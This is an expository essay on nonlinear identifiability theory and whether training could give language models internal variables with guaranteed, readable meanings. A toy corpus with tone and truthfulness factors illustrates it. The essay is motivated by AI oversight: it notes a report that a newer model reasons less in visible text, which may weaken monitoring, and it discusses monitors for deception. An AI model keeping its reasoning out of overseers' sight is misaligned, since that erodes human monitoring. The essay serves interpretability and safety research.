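# Can a Language Model Be Trained to Have Readable Internal Representations? What Nonlinear Identifiability Results Allow

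## What would it mean for a representation to be legible by construction?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, design a training process and let it run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that result, and almost never do. The trained model turns a text into long lists of numbers, its internal representation, and computes its output from them, but nobody chose what any single number should stand for.

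Most interpretability research is post-hoc. Researchers take a finished network that was trained without regard to explanation and look for patterns in its numbers that match something they can name. The alternative is to change the training itself. A model is legible by construction when its training procedure, and not a later analysis, ensures that stated internal variables have known, human-readable meanings. The guarantee covers only those variables, not the whole network. For example, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained a language model this way at the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they offer answers to specified questions about the model's outputs and don't claim to explain every neuron. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay by hisku, uses "legible by construction" for a model that people could read without relying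 on any particular explanation method.

One practical reason to want legible representations is monitoring. Developers can follow some of a model's reasoning by reading what it writes out before it answers. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey worries that monitoring by reading text will get worse. Monitoring a model's internal variables instead requires knowing what those variables mean. Whether training can guarantee such meanings is largely a question about identifiability, a concept statisticians developed long before language models existed.

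### A corpus with two hidden factors

Suppose a writer produces thousands of paragraphs about geography. Before each one, the writer draws two independent numbers between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The first sets the tone, from curt (−1) to warm (1). The second sets the share of claims that are true, from none (−1) through half (0) to all (1). A paragraph that opens "What a lovely question! The capital of France is Lyon" probably had a high first number and a low second one. Readers see the paragraphs but not the numbers.

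Tone and truthfulness are the latent factors here, the unobserved variables that helped to produce the data. We write them as z = (z₁, z₂). The mixing function f is the writer's way of turning these two numbers into a paragraph, x = f(z). We assume that different pairs of numbers always lead to different paragraphs, so the text contains enough information to recover the pair. An encoder is a network that takes in a paragraph and outputs a vector h, its representation of the paragraph. The ideal encoder would undo f and output z itself.

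In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a real corpus similar to this one. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences, each labeled for sentiment, tense, voice (active or passive) and subject domain, so that they could compare a model's internals with these labels, which ordinary text lacks.

### What the data can fix

A statistical model is identifiable when different settings of its unknowns always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reports heads if the number is zero or more. Heads comes up about 69% of the time whether μ = 1 and σ = 2 or μ = 2 and σ = 4, because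 the chance depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. More tosses would give a better estimate of that ratio, but neither more tosses nor a better estimation method could determine μ and σ separately.

For a representation, then, we have to ask how much of z the data and the stated assumptions determine, and what ambiguity remains. The table shows three paragraphs from the toy corpus and the two numbers an encoder might output for each, at three grades of recovery.

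| Paragraph | Tone, truthfulness | No recovery | Up to a linear map | Up to permutation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, mostly false | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.80, 0.60 | −0.2, 1.4 | 2.4, 0.3 |
| Warm, mostly true | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.80, 0.60 | 1.4, −0.2 | −2.4, 0.3 |
| Slightly curt, half true | −0.2, 0 | −0.19, −0.06 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, −0.1 |

In the "no recovery" column, the encoder has mixed the factors by rotating each point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by an angle that grows with the point's distance from it. The angle is 18 degrees for the last paragraph and 90 for the other two. The output keeps all the information but is close to useless for reading the factors. The first number follows tone among mild paragraphs, which lie near the origin, but follows truthfulness with the sign reversed among stronger ones. An inspector who had learned from mild paragraphs that a negative value means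 curtness would call the warm, mostly true paragraph very curt.

Recovery up to a linear map means that an unknown matrix may still blend the factors. In the table, the first number is tone plus truthfulness and the second is tone minus truthfulness. The first number is −0.2 for both the warm lie and the harmless half-true paragraph, so watching it alone would not catch the lie. But half the difference between the two numbers equals the truthfulness of every paragraph in the corpus, including those in the table. An inspector who already knows the tone and truthfulness of a handful of paragraphs can work out the blend and undo it for the rest. This grade of recovery is therefore more useful than it sounds, provided someone thought to ask about truthfulness.

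Recovery up to permutation and rescaling separates the factors. For example, the first number might be truthfulness times −3 and the second might be half the tone. The inspector does not know which number measures which factor, or whether a higher number means more or less of it, but can find out by reading a few paragraphs that score at either end of each scale. When the mixing is nonlinear, the scale of each recovered factor may also be unevenly stretched.

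Which grade is achievable depends on the assumptions. The classic case, linear independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that the factors s are independent of one another and are mixed by an unknown matrix, x = As. It fails if the factors follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves). A plot of two independent Gaussian factors with equal spread is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal how far the matrix rotated it. Factors like those of the toy corpus, with every value equally likely, fill a square instead. The only rotations and reflections that leave the square unchanged swap the two factors or change their signs, which is the ambiguity that remains in the best grade. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA finds the right angle by searching for the directions in which the data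 look least Gaussian. Once f may be any smooth, invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the true factors, and the rest of the subject starts from this difficulty.

All this concerns structural identifiability, which is recovery of the factors that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish it from statistical identifiability, which is agreement between independent training runs. Formally, they require any two best-fitting encoders to match within an error ε, up to a simple transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this kind of agreement for a large family of models. With unlimited data and computing power, their learned representations differ from one another only by a linear map. If two runs on the toy corpus both output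 "tone plus truthfulness" as their first number, they agree perfectly, but neither has isolated a factor. Agreement is still useful, because a label that researchers work out for one run would carry over to the next. It is also much easier to check than recovery, because anyone with the computing budget can train a model twice without knowing the true factors.

### How a language model holds its variables

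At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector h with d entries. It also stores a vector w(y) for every token y (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The model scores each token by multiplying h and w(y) entry by entry and adding up the products, written ℓ(y) = h · w(y). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens v, so p(y) = exp ℓ(y) / Σ exp ℓ(v). For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text, and this objective does not reward making h readable.

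Two numbers are enough to hold the toy corpus's two factors, but language has far more properties worth tracking than h has entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store these properties, or features, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks. The example in *Math for AI safety* (2026) has five features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. If the two are not neighbours, the reading is only 0.19. The scheme works only because few features are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, but it would explain why single neurons often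 respond to several unrelated things.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit, after training, to a model's hidden states on labelled texts. If some weighted sum of the entries of h predicts truthfulness on new paragraphs, truthfulness is linearly decodable. A probe can score well just by memorising which words go with which label, so careful studies also fit probes to random labels for comparison. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to test for this, which is to delete the decodable direction and measure whether the model's predictions get worse.

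A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Training balances rebuilding h accurately against keeping most entries at zero. A person or another model then names an entry by examining the texts that activate it. The rebuilt vector never quite equals h, so the analyst is studying an approximation of the model, an objection raised in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026).

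### Four separate demands

For an internal variable to be of use to someone checking a model for danger, four things have to hold.

1. The variable recovers a factor behind the data, at a stated grade.
2. A person can understand that factor.
3. The model's output depends on the variable.
4. The factor bears on safety.

A representation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the next. For example, recovering a factor doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. An identifiability theorem can guarantee that training isolates a factor, but it doesn't supply a name for that factor. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti concede that the components in deep learning are often very hard to interpret, and suggest that they may be mainly useful in other ways, such as biomarkers that help a doctor classify patients. Whether people could in principle understand the non-human concepts inside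 language models is an open question, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). People can also make the opposite mistake and read familiar meanings into whatever they find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of topic modelling, an older method for sorting documents, which led people to put sensible labels on arbitrary clusters. Such mistakes can be impossible to detect from the data. If the writer of the toy corpus had used a single number for both tone and truthfulness, no test on that corpus could distinguish a warmth variable from a truth variable.

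A variable that people understand may still do little in the model, or do something else. A probe can be perfectly accurate while the model ignores what it detects. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE features tracked a single concept in their labelled sentences. But when they artificially increased the best feature for each concept and measured the changes near the output, the effect on the intended concept, averaged over concepts, was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the type of SAE. Their corpus had only four concepts and simple sentences, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that adjusting a feature that tracks one concept can also change others.

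A developer can instead build in the dependence with a concept bottleneck, a layer of labelled variables through which the prediction must pass. This ensures that the model uses the variables, but people may still misunderstand them, since a variable can also carry leakage, information beyond what its label says. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. They define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions: the variables take part in computing the output, their scores predict the effect of an edit, edits stay within what training covered, the descriptions are accurate, and the variables account for a set share of each prediction. These conditions specify understanding and use in more detail than the list above. They do not require the variables to recover the factors behind the data, which is reasonable when a developer chooses the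 concepts in advance. They also do not require relevance to safety.

Relevance is easy to overlook because a demonstration works just as well without it. A language model with a separate, readable tone variable that shaped every reply would meet the first three demands but wouldn't help anyone detect a lie. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of their field's goals. The toy corpus's truthfulness factor seems closer to that goal, but it only measures whether the claims in a paragraph are true of the world. A monitor for deception would need to detect whether the model makes claims that it internally represents as false.

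## Why can data alone not reveal the factors behind it?

In the linear case, x = As, an analyst can first whiten the data, transforming them linearly so that every variable has unit variance and no two are correlated. The analyst then only needs to find a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Correlations cannot determine it because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, while the matrix A has n² unknown entries. The independence of the factors can determine the rotation, unless the factors are Gaussian (see the previous section).

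With two factors, a few lines of algebra show why. Let y₁ and y₂ be the analyst's candidates for the true factors s₁ and s₂, off by a rotation through an angle θ:

s₁ = y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ, s₂ = −y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ.

Because the true factors are independent, the log density is a sum, log p₁(s₁) + log p₂(s₂). If the candidates are independent as well, the same quantity must also split into a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating such a sum once by y₁ and once by y₂ gives zero, so

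cos θ sin θ × [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0.

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the analyst has the true factors, with at most their order and signs changed. Otherwise the bracket must be zero for all s₁ and s₂. Since each can vary while the other stays fixed, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian. Therefore, if at least one of the two factors is non-Gaussian, θ must be a multiple of 90 degrees. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition for any number of factors, which is that at most one may be Gaussian.

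Independence could identify the factors in the linear case because only one angle was unknown. A smooth nonlinear f also behaves like a matrix near any one point, but the matrix changes from point to point, so the analyst has a new angle to find at each one.

### Independent and still wrong

The statistician Georges Darmois found in 1952 that assuming the factors are independent is not enough to recover them from the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised his construction in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). Hyvärinen summarises the result in *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, where he writes that the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure".

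Darmois's construction works with percentile ranks. Suppose two measurements of each paragraph in the toy corpus, x₁ and x₂, together hold all the information about its tone and truthfulness. Define

- y₁ = F(x₁), the share of all paragraphs whose first measurement is no larger than x₁;
- y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), the share of paragraphs with the same first measurement whose second is no larger than x₂.

Percentile ranks of a continuous quantity are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. So y₂ has the same even spread in every group of paragraphs that share a value of x₁, and knowing y₁ doesn't help predict y₂. The two are therefore independent, no matter how x₁ and x₂ were generated.

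For example, let x₁ be tone plus truthfulness and x₂ tone minus truthfulness, the linear blend from the table in the previous section. The warm, mostly false paragraph measures (−0.2, 1.4) and the slightly curt, half-true one (−0.2, −0.2). The construction turns these into (0.41, 0.89) and (0.41, 0.44). Its first "factor" is just x₁ on a new scale, so both paragraphs still get the same value. Linear ICA would have separated tone from truthfulness here. An analyst who allows nonlinear functions can no longer tell that answer from a wrong one, because this wrong pair also passes the independence test.

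Starting with x₂ instead of x₁, or with almost any function of the two, gives many more wrong pairs. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because by independence alone any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. Knowing the distributions of the true factors in advance doesn't help, since the analyst can stretch y₁ and y₂ separately to match them exactly. Gresele and colleagues note that the construction produces independent outputs even when the true factors are not independent. Finding independent components is therefore not evidence that the true factors are independent.

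### A rotation in disguise

A second construction produces the same rotation problem for factors that are not Gaussian. It is easiest to follow if we rescale both factors of the toy corpus to run from 0 to 1, which makes the second factor the share of true claims.

For example, a very warm, half-true paragraph is at (0.9, 0.5). We first replace each number with its Gaussian score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the distribution below it. Since 90% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0, the scores are (1.28, 0). We then rotate this point by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91). Finally, we turn the rotated scores back into shares, which gives (0.82, 0.82). The table shows the same calculation for two more paragraphs.

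| Paragraph | Tone, share true | Gaussian scores | After rotation | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very warm, half true | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Neutral, mostly false | 0.5, 0.1 | 0, −1.28 | 0.91, −0.91 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| Very warm, mostly false | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.28, −1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.5 |

Across the whole corpus, the scores in the middle step are two independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them does not change their joint distribution, and the last step makes each score uniform again. The new scores are therefore independent and uniform, like the original pair, but each one mixes tone with truthfulness. For example, the first new score is 0.82 both for a very warm paragraph that is half true and for a neutral one that is mostly false.

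The rival account of the corpus still needs a mixing function that starts from the new pair. We can build one by reversing the three steps and then applying the writer's f. It produces the same paragraphs with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell the two accounts apart from any corpus, however large. Any other angle would also work. The angle may even grow with the distance from the centre, since such a twist leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, and then no single matrix could undo it.

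Gresele and colleagues point out that knowing how the factors vary together, for example that warm paragraphs in this corpus tend to be false, would not help identify them, even if the analyst knew their joint distribution exactly. Darmois's construction can turn dependent factors into independent ones, and a rotation can then blend them. Reversing the construction gives the blended factors the same joint distribution as the original ones.

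### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about disentanglement, the usual name in machine learning for giving each factor its own variable. Let z be two or more independent factors with any continuous distributions. Then infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one at almost every point. The proof follows the three steps above, but replaces the 45-degree rotation with a matrix that has no zero entries.

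Suppose a training method yields a representation that perfectly separates tone from truthfulness. The same representation thoroughly mixes the rival pair of factors, which explains the text equally well. Because the method has only the text, it would produce this representation whichever pair was the true one, so it cannot be right in both cases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assuming both that the method arrives at a particular kind of solution and that the true factors behind the data are of that kind.

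Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder network that compresses each image into a few latent numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises latent numbers that stray from a standard Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that assuming Gaussian latents makes matters worse, because it adds the classical rotation problem to the nonlinear one. Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE variants, each with an extra pressure towards disentanglement, on seven sets of simple images with known factors such as shape, position and colour. They tried six strengths of that pressure and 50 random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, training more than 12,000 models in all.

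The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Developers also can't reliably recognise the lucky runs, because computing a disentanglement score requires the true factors, which they don't have. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found none that reliably identified the better models. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the score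 were different. Choosing a score is also difficult, because the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version of the study.

Differences between seeds do not prove that the theorem is the cause, since training can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. The failure of the label-free measures is stronger evidence, because we would expect it if blended and separated solutions fit the data about equally well. However, the images were toy-like, and the experimenters fixed the range of settings in advance, so some variants might have done better with other settings.

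### Why some networks find the factors anyway

The theorem establishes that wrong solutions exist that fit the data as well as the true one, but training may not reach them. Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that the task may still be feasible in practice. Every combination of network and optimiser has an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Defenders of learning from data alone can argue that this bias might favour the true factors. The rival solutions do look contrived, and Gresele and colleagues call both constructions "non-generic". The disguised rotation is non-generic because its mixing function has to be tailored to the distribution of the factors.

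However, a general bias towards simple functions would not be enough. If the model's latent numbers are Gaussian, as in a standard VAE, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The decoder can absorb the rotation by changing the weights of its first layer, so the rotated network is no larger or more complicated than the original. Yet VAEs often line up their latent numbers with the factors, far more than this argument would suggest.

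Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a shortcut in the encoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent number, and training adds random noise of that variance before the decoder rebuilds the image. Engineers usually make the noise in each latent number independent of the noise in the others, mostly to simplify the computation. The noise then has its own axes, so rotating the latent numbers can change the training loss.

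In their worked example, a decoder turns two latent numbers, a and b, into three outputs: 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in a adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the squared error of the outputs, and noise in b adds 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 times its variance. The VAE's penalty discourages precision. In simplified form, it fixes the product of the two noise variances, so reducing one raises the other. With that product set to 1, the smallest possible error from noise is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Rotating the latent numbers by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to compensate leaves the noiseless outputs unchanged. But the multipliers become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to about 52.4. Training therefore discourages this rotation, although both versions fit the data equally well.

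In general, this error depends on the lengths of the decoder's columns. Each column records how the output changes when one latent number changes. Rotating the latent numbers keeps the area between the columns fixed, so the product of their lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular. The same holds near each point for a nonlinear decoder. Training therefore favors latent numbers whose effects on the output are perpendicular, and these need not be the true factors. In the example, the columns for a and b are not quite perpendicular, and another rotation would reduce the error to about 23.2. If a and b were the true factors, this VAE would learn slightly different ones. If two factors had perpendicular effects of equal size, any rotation would leave the columns perpendicular and the error unchanged, so reducing the error would not identify the true factors.

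Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the shortcut. They used the β-VAE, a variant with a heavier penalty, on dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes, and scored disentanglement from 0 to 1. The usual version averaged 0.33, but the score fell to 0.12 when they let the noise in different latent numbers be correlated. A plain autoencoder with no noise scored 0.09. A developer might well see the more flexible encoder as an improvement, but adopting it would lose most of the alignment.

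Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, made the bias exact for decoders that add almost no noise of their own. With the best possible encoder, they proved, the quantity that a VAE maximises approaches

log p(x) − [ Σₖ log ‖∂f/∂zₖ‖ − log |det J| ],

where J is the matrix whose columns are the derivatives ∂f/∂zₖ. The first term measures how well the model fits the data and is the same for all the rival accounts. The bracket is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In experiments on synthetic data and images, VAEs recovered the true factors when those factors really did have perpendicular effects. The proof assumes as many latent numbers as observed variables, whereas VAEs usually have far fewer. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that perpendicular effects were not known to guarantee full recovery, although the condition excludes the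 standard counterexamples.

Their formula makes explicit an assumption that had been met by accident, so people can now examine it. Before using a VAE on the toy corpus, someone can ask whether tone and truthfulness change the text in perpendicular directions. There is no obvious reason why they should. A writer who makes a paragraph warmer may add flattering claims, which are often false.

### When the bias stops helping

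In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested what happens when the data lack the convenient structure. They altered the images slightly but kept the factors that generated them the same. First they trained β-VAEs from several seeds and picked the most and least disentangled. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image, which made the least disentangled model's representation easier to decode and the most disentangled model's harder. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images.

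They used a score that compares, for each factor, how much information the most informative latent number carries about it with how much the second most informative carries. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, the β-VAE's average score fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same magnitude did not lower the score (0.66), so the pattern's structure caused the drop, not its size. On dSprites the score fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14, so the structure may account for only part of that drop. Retuning the models on Shapes3D helped little unless the penalty was so strong that they stopped encoding some of the factors.

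Zietlow and colleagues designed these patterns to cause failure, and ordinary data may cause less of it. They leave open whether real data reliably have the structure that VAEs exploit. Still, the altered images contained the same factors as the originals and looked much like them, and a developer could not have told from the training objective that the latent numbers had changed their meaning.

A bias that nobody has specified cannot provide an identifiability guarantee, though it may well lead to the right factors, perhaps on every dataset where someone has checked. A guarantee states a condition on the data under which training recovers the factors. With an unspecified bias, that condition is unknown, so a developer cannot check whether a new corpus meets it, or whether a change of optimiser or architecture has altered it. Checking the recovered factors directly requires labels for them,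 and those labels are hardest to get for a property like deceptive intent.

Even when a method has an identifiability proof, the condition the proof assumes may not be why the method works in practice. The Slow-VAE, one of the models that Zietlow and colleagues tested, has a proof based on how factors change over time. But its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13 after the change, which suggests that much of its success depended on the same accidental structure in the images as the other methods' did. Permutation contrastive learning was the only disentangling method whose score did not fall, at 0.44 before the change and 0.47 after. It also relies on the order of observations in time, but it is not a VAE and has no noisy encoder to exploit that structure.

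## What does an observed side variable add?

A side variable, which researchers usually write as u, is an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent factors. One example is the order in time that permutation contrastive learning relies on. For a paragraph of text, u might be the website that published it.

Suppose the writer of the toy corpus writes for two websites and turns tone and truthfulness into text the same way for both. The first site gets the original distribution of paragraphs. The second gets more paragraphs that are almost entirely true or almost entirely false. For the Gaussian scores from the previous section, the standard deviation of truthfulness is 1 on the first site and 2 on the second, while the distribution of tone is the same on both.

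The rival account in that section rotated the scores by 45 degrees. On the first site, both the true and the rotated scores are independent. On the second site, the true scores are still independent, but the rotated ones have a correlation of −0.6. An analyst who requires one encoder to give independent outputs on both sites can therefore reject this rival, because its mixing function was chosen to fit the first site's distribution of the factors and does not fit the second.

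The side variable has to change the factors in different enough ways, and the theorems specify how many changes are enough. If the second site doubled the spread of both scores, the cloud of points would still be round and we still couldn't detect the rotation. Shifting only the averages, say towards warmer and less truthful paragraphs, would also leave the cloud round.

### From time segments to any side variable

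Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method. They cut a time series into segments and trained a network to predict which segment each observation came from. They then discarded the classifier and kept the last hidden layer, h(x).

To see why this layer contains the factors, suppose that in segment τ the log density of factor i is λᵢ(τ) q(zᵢ) plus a constant. Here q is a fixed function such as −|z|, and λᵢ(τ) sets how tightly the factor clusters around zero. A perfect classifier's score for segment τ is the log of how much more probable x is in that segment than in segment 1. The mixing function stretches and squeezes space in the same way in both segments, so its contribution cancels and leaves

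w(τ) · h(x) + b(τ) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) + constant,

where w(τ) and b(τ) are the classifier's weights. Every segment after the first supplies one such equation. With n factors and at least n + 1 segments that differ in independent enough ways, the equations can only hold if each q(zᵢ) is a linear blend of the entries of h(x). Linear ICA can then undo the blend, because the q(zᵢ) are independent and non-Gaussian.

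This yields the size of each factor but not its sign. If truthfulness runs from −1 for an entirely false paragraph to 1 for an entirely true one, an inspector could not tell the two apart. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data determine the sign when q depends only on size, but they warn that their method for finding it may be very hard to implement.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) allows the side variable u to be something other than time. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from a different, randomly chosen observation. In the toy corpus, each paragraph would be paired with either the right website or a random one. The network's score must be a sum with one term per hidden unit, Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), which mirrors the assumption that the factors are independent once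 u is known.

They prove that with unlimited data and an invertible h, each hidden unit recovers one factor up to a stretching of its scale. At any point, the log density of each factor has a slope and a curvature, and the proof requires 2n + 1 values of u across which these 2n numbers change in linearly independent ways. This condition fails for the simplest distributions, where a linear blend remains.

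Many things can serve as u, including a class label, a position in an image, or the sound that accompanies a video. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues show in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* that dependence over time or space can even replace an observed u. But Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn against calculating u from x, because the factors may then stop being independent given u. Suppose we sort the toy corpus by whether a paragraph would draw complaints, and readers complain about paragraphs that are either curt or false. Among the paragraphs with complaints, the warm ones are nearly all false, so tone and truthfulness are dependent. Using the website as u avoids this problem if the website was chosen before the paragraph was written.

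### How many values of u are enough?

The best-known version of the theory is the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, from Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. An ordinary VAE assumes the same distribution of latent numbers for every observation. The iVAE lets it depend on u:

p(z | u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ).

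The product over i means the factors are independent given u. Each factor has a baseline shape Qᵢ and k statistics Tᵢⱼ, and the weights λᵢⱼ(u) set how strongly each statistic counts under condition u. The term Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this form an exponential family. A Gaussian factor whose mean μ and standard deviation σ both depend on u has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

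Now suppose a rival model, with its own factors ẑ, statistics T̂ and weights λ̂, gives x the same distribution under every u. In each model, log p(x | u) has a part that depends only on x, a part that depends only on u, and the product T(z) · λ(u), which links the two. Subtracting the equation for one reference condition u₀ removes the part that depends only on x, including everything contributed by the unknown mixing function:

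T(z) · [λ(u) − λ(u₀)] = T̂(ẑ) · [λ̂(u) − λ̂(u₀)] + constant.

Each further value of u gives one linear equation for the nk numbers in T(z). We can solve for them if nk further values have linearly independent difference vectors λ(u) − λ(u₀). The solution is T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c, where A is an invertible matrix, so the true statistics and the rival's differ only by a linear map and a shift.

The theorem therefore needs nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. The toy corpus, with two factors and k = 2, needs five websites, and a corpus with 1,000 factors and the same k needs 2,001. A million websites that differed only in tone would not be sufficiently different, because their difference vectors would contain nothing about truthfulness. A million websites would also be insufficient if truthfulness always fell in proportion as warmth rose.

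In many cases the blend A goes away too. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if k is at least 2 and the mixing function is smooth enough, the factors can be recovered up to permutation and a stretching of each one. The same holds for k = 1 if the statistic is not monotonic, as when u changes only a factor's variance. But if the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means, the blend remains, for the same reason that shifting the round cloud didn't help.

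Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data with five factors and 40 conditions, far more than the 11 that five factors need at k = 2. They paired each recovered variable with a true factor and averaged the correlations, a score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The iVAE scored above 0.95, while three VAEs without u failed to recover the factors. In another test, one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without separating the factors, but the iVAE still separated them. The language a text is written in could be a side variable of this kind, since a few common words are enough to identify it.

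In the published version, Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, which would include the tokens of a text. They later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, but they still report experiments suggesting that recovery is possible with discrete data.

### Pairs and interventions

Side information can also come from showing the same content with only a few factors changed. The very warm, half-true paragraph and the very warm, mostly false one in the previous section differ only in truthfulness, but both numbers in the rotated pair change, from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.97, 0.5). Training can therefore favour encoders in which few outputs change between such versions.

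*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) develops this approach for images. According to the summary in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the factors become identifiable if the analyst knows how many changed in each pair, even without knowing which ones. The pairs still need to differ in which factors change, because two factors that always change together would look like one. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a general framework for deciding when such weak supervision is enough, and applies it to labels for only some factors, matched pairs, and pairs ranked by a factor.

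An intervention changes the process that generates a factor. It is perfect if it also removes the factor's dependence on other factors. Suppose the writer tends to flatter when warm, which lowers truthfulness. Rolling dice to set the share of true claims, whatever the tone, would be a perfect intervention. Telling the writer to be more careful would be an imperfect one, because warm paragraphs would still tend to be less truthful.

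Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that perfect interventions that fix a factor's value can identify the factors up to permutation and scaling. The proof assumes nothing about how the factors are distributed or depend on each other, whereas the iVAE requires them to be independent given u. With imperfect interventions, each recovered factor may be mixed with a few others.

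The number of datasets needed is lower than for the iVAE, but it still grows with the number of factors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that unaltered data plus one perfect intervention on each factor are enough in its setting, and that one intervention fewer is not. For 1,000 factors, that means 1,001 datasets. The analyst may not need to know which intervention affected which factor. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that this knowledge is unnecessary for two factors, given unaltered data and one perfect intervention on each. Three datasets could therefore be enough for the toy corpus.

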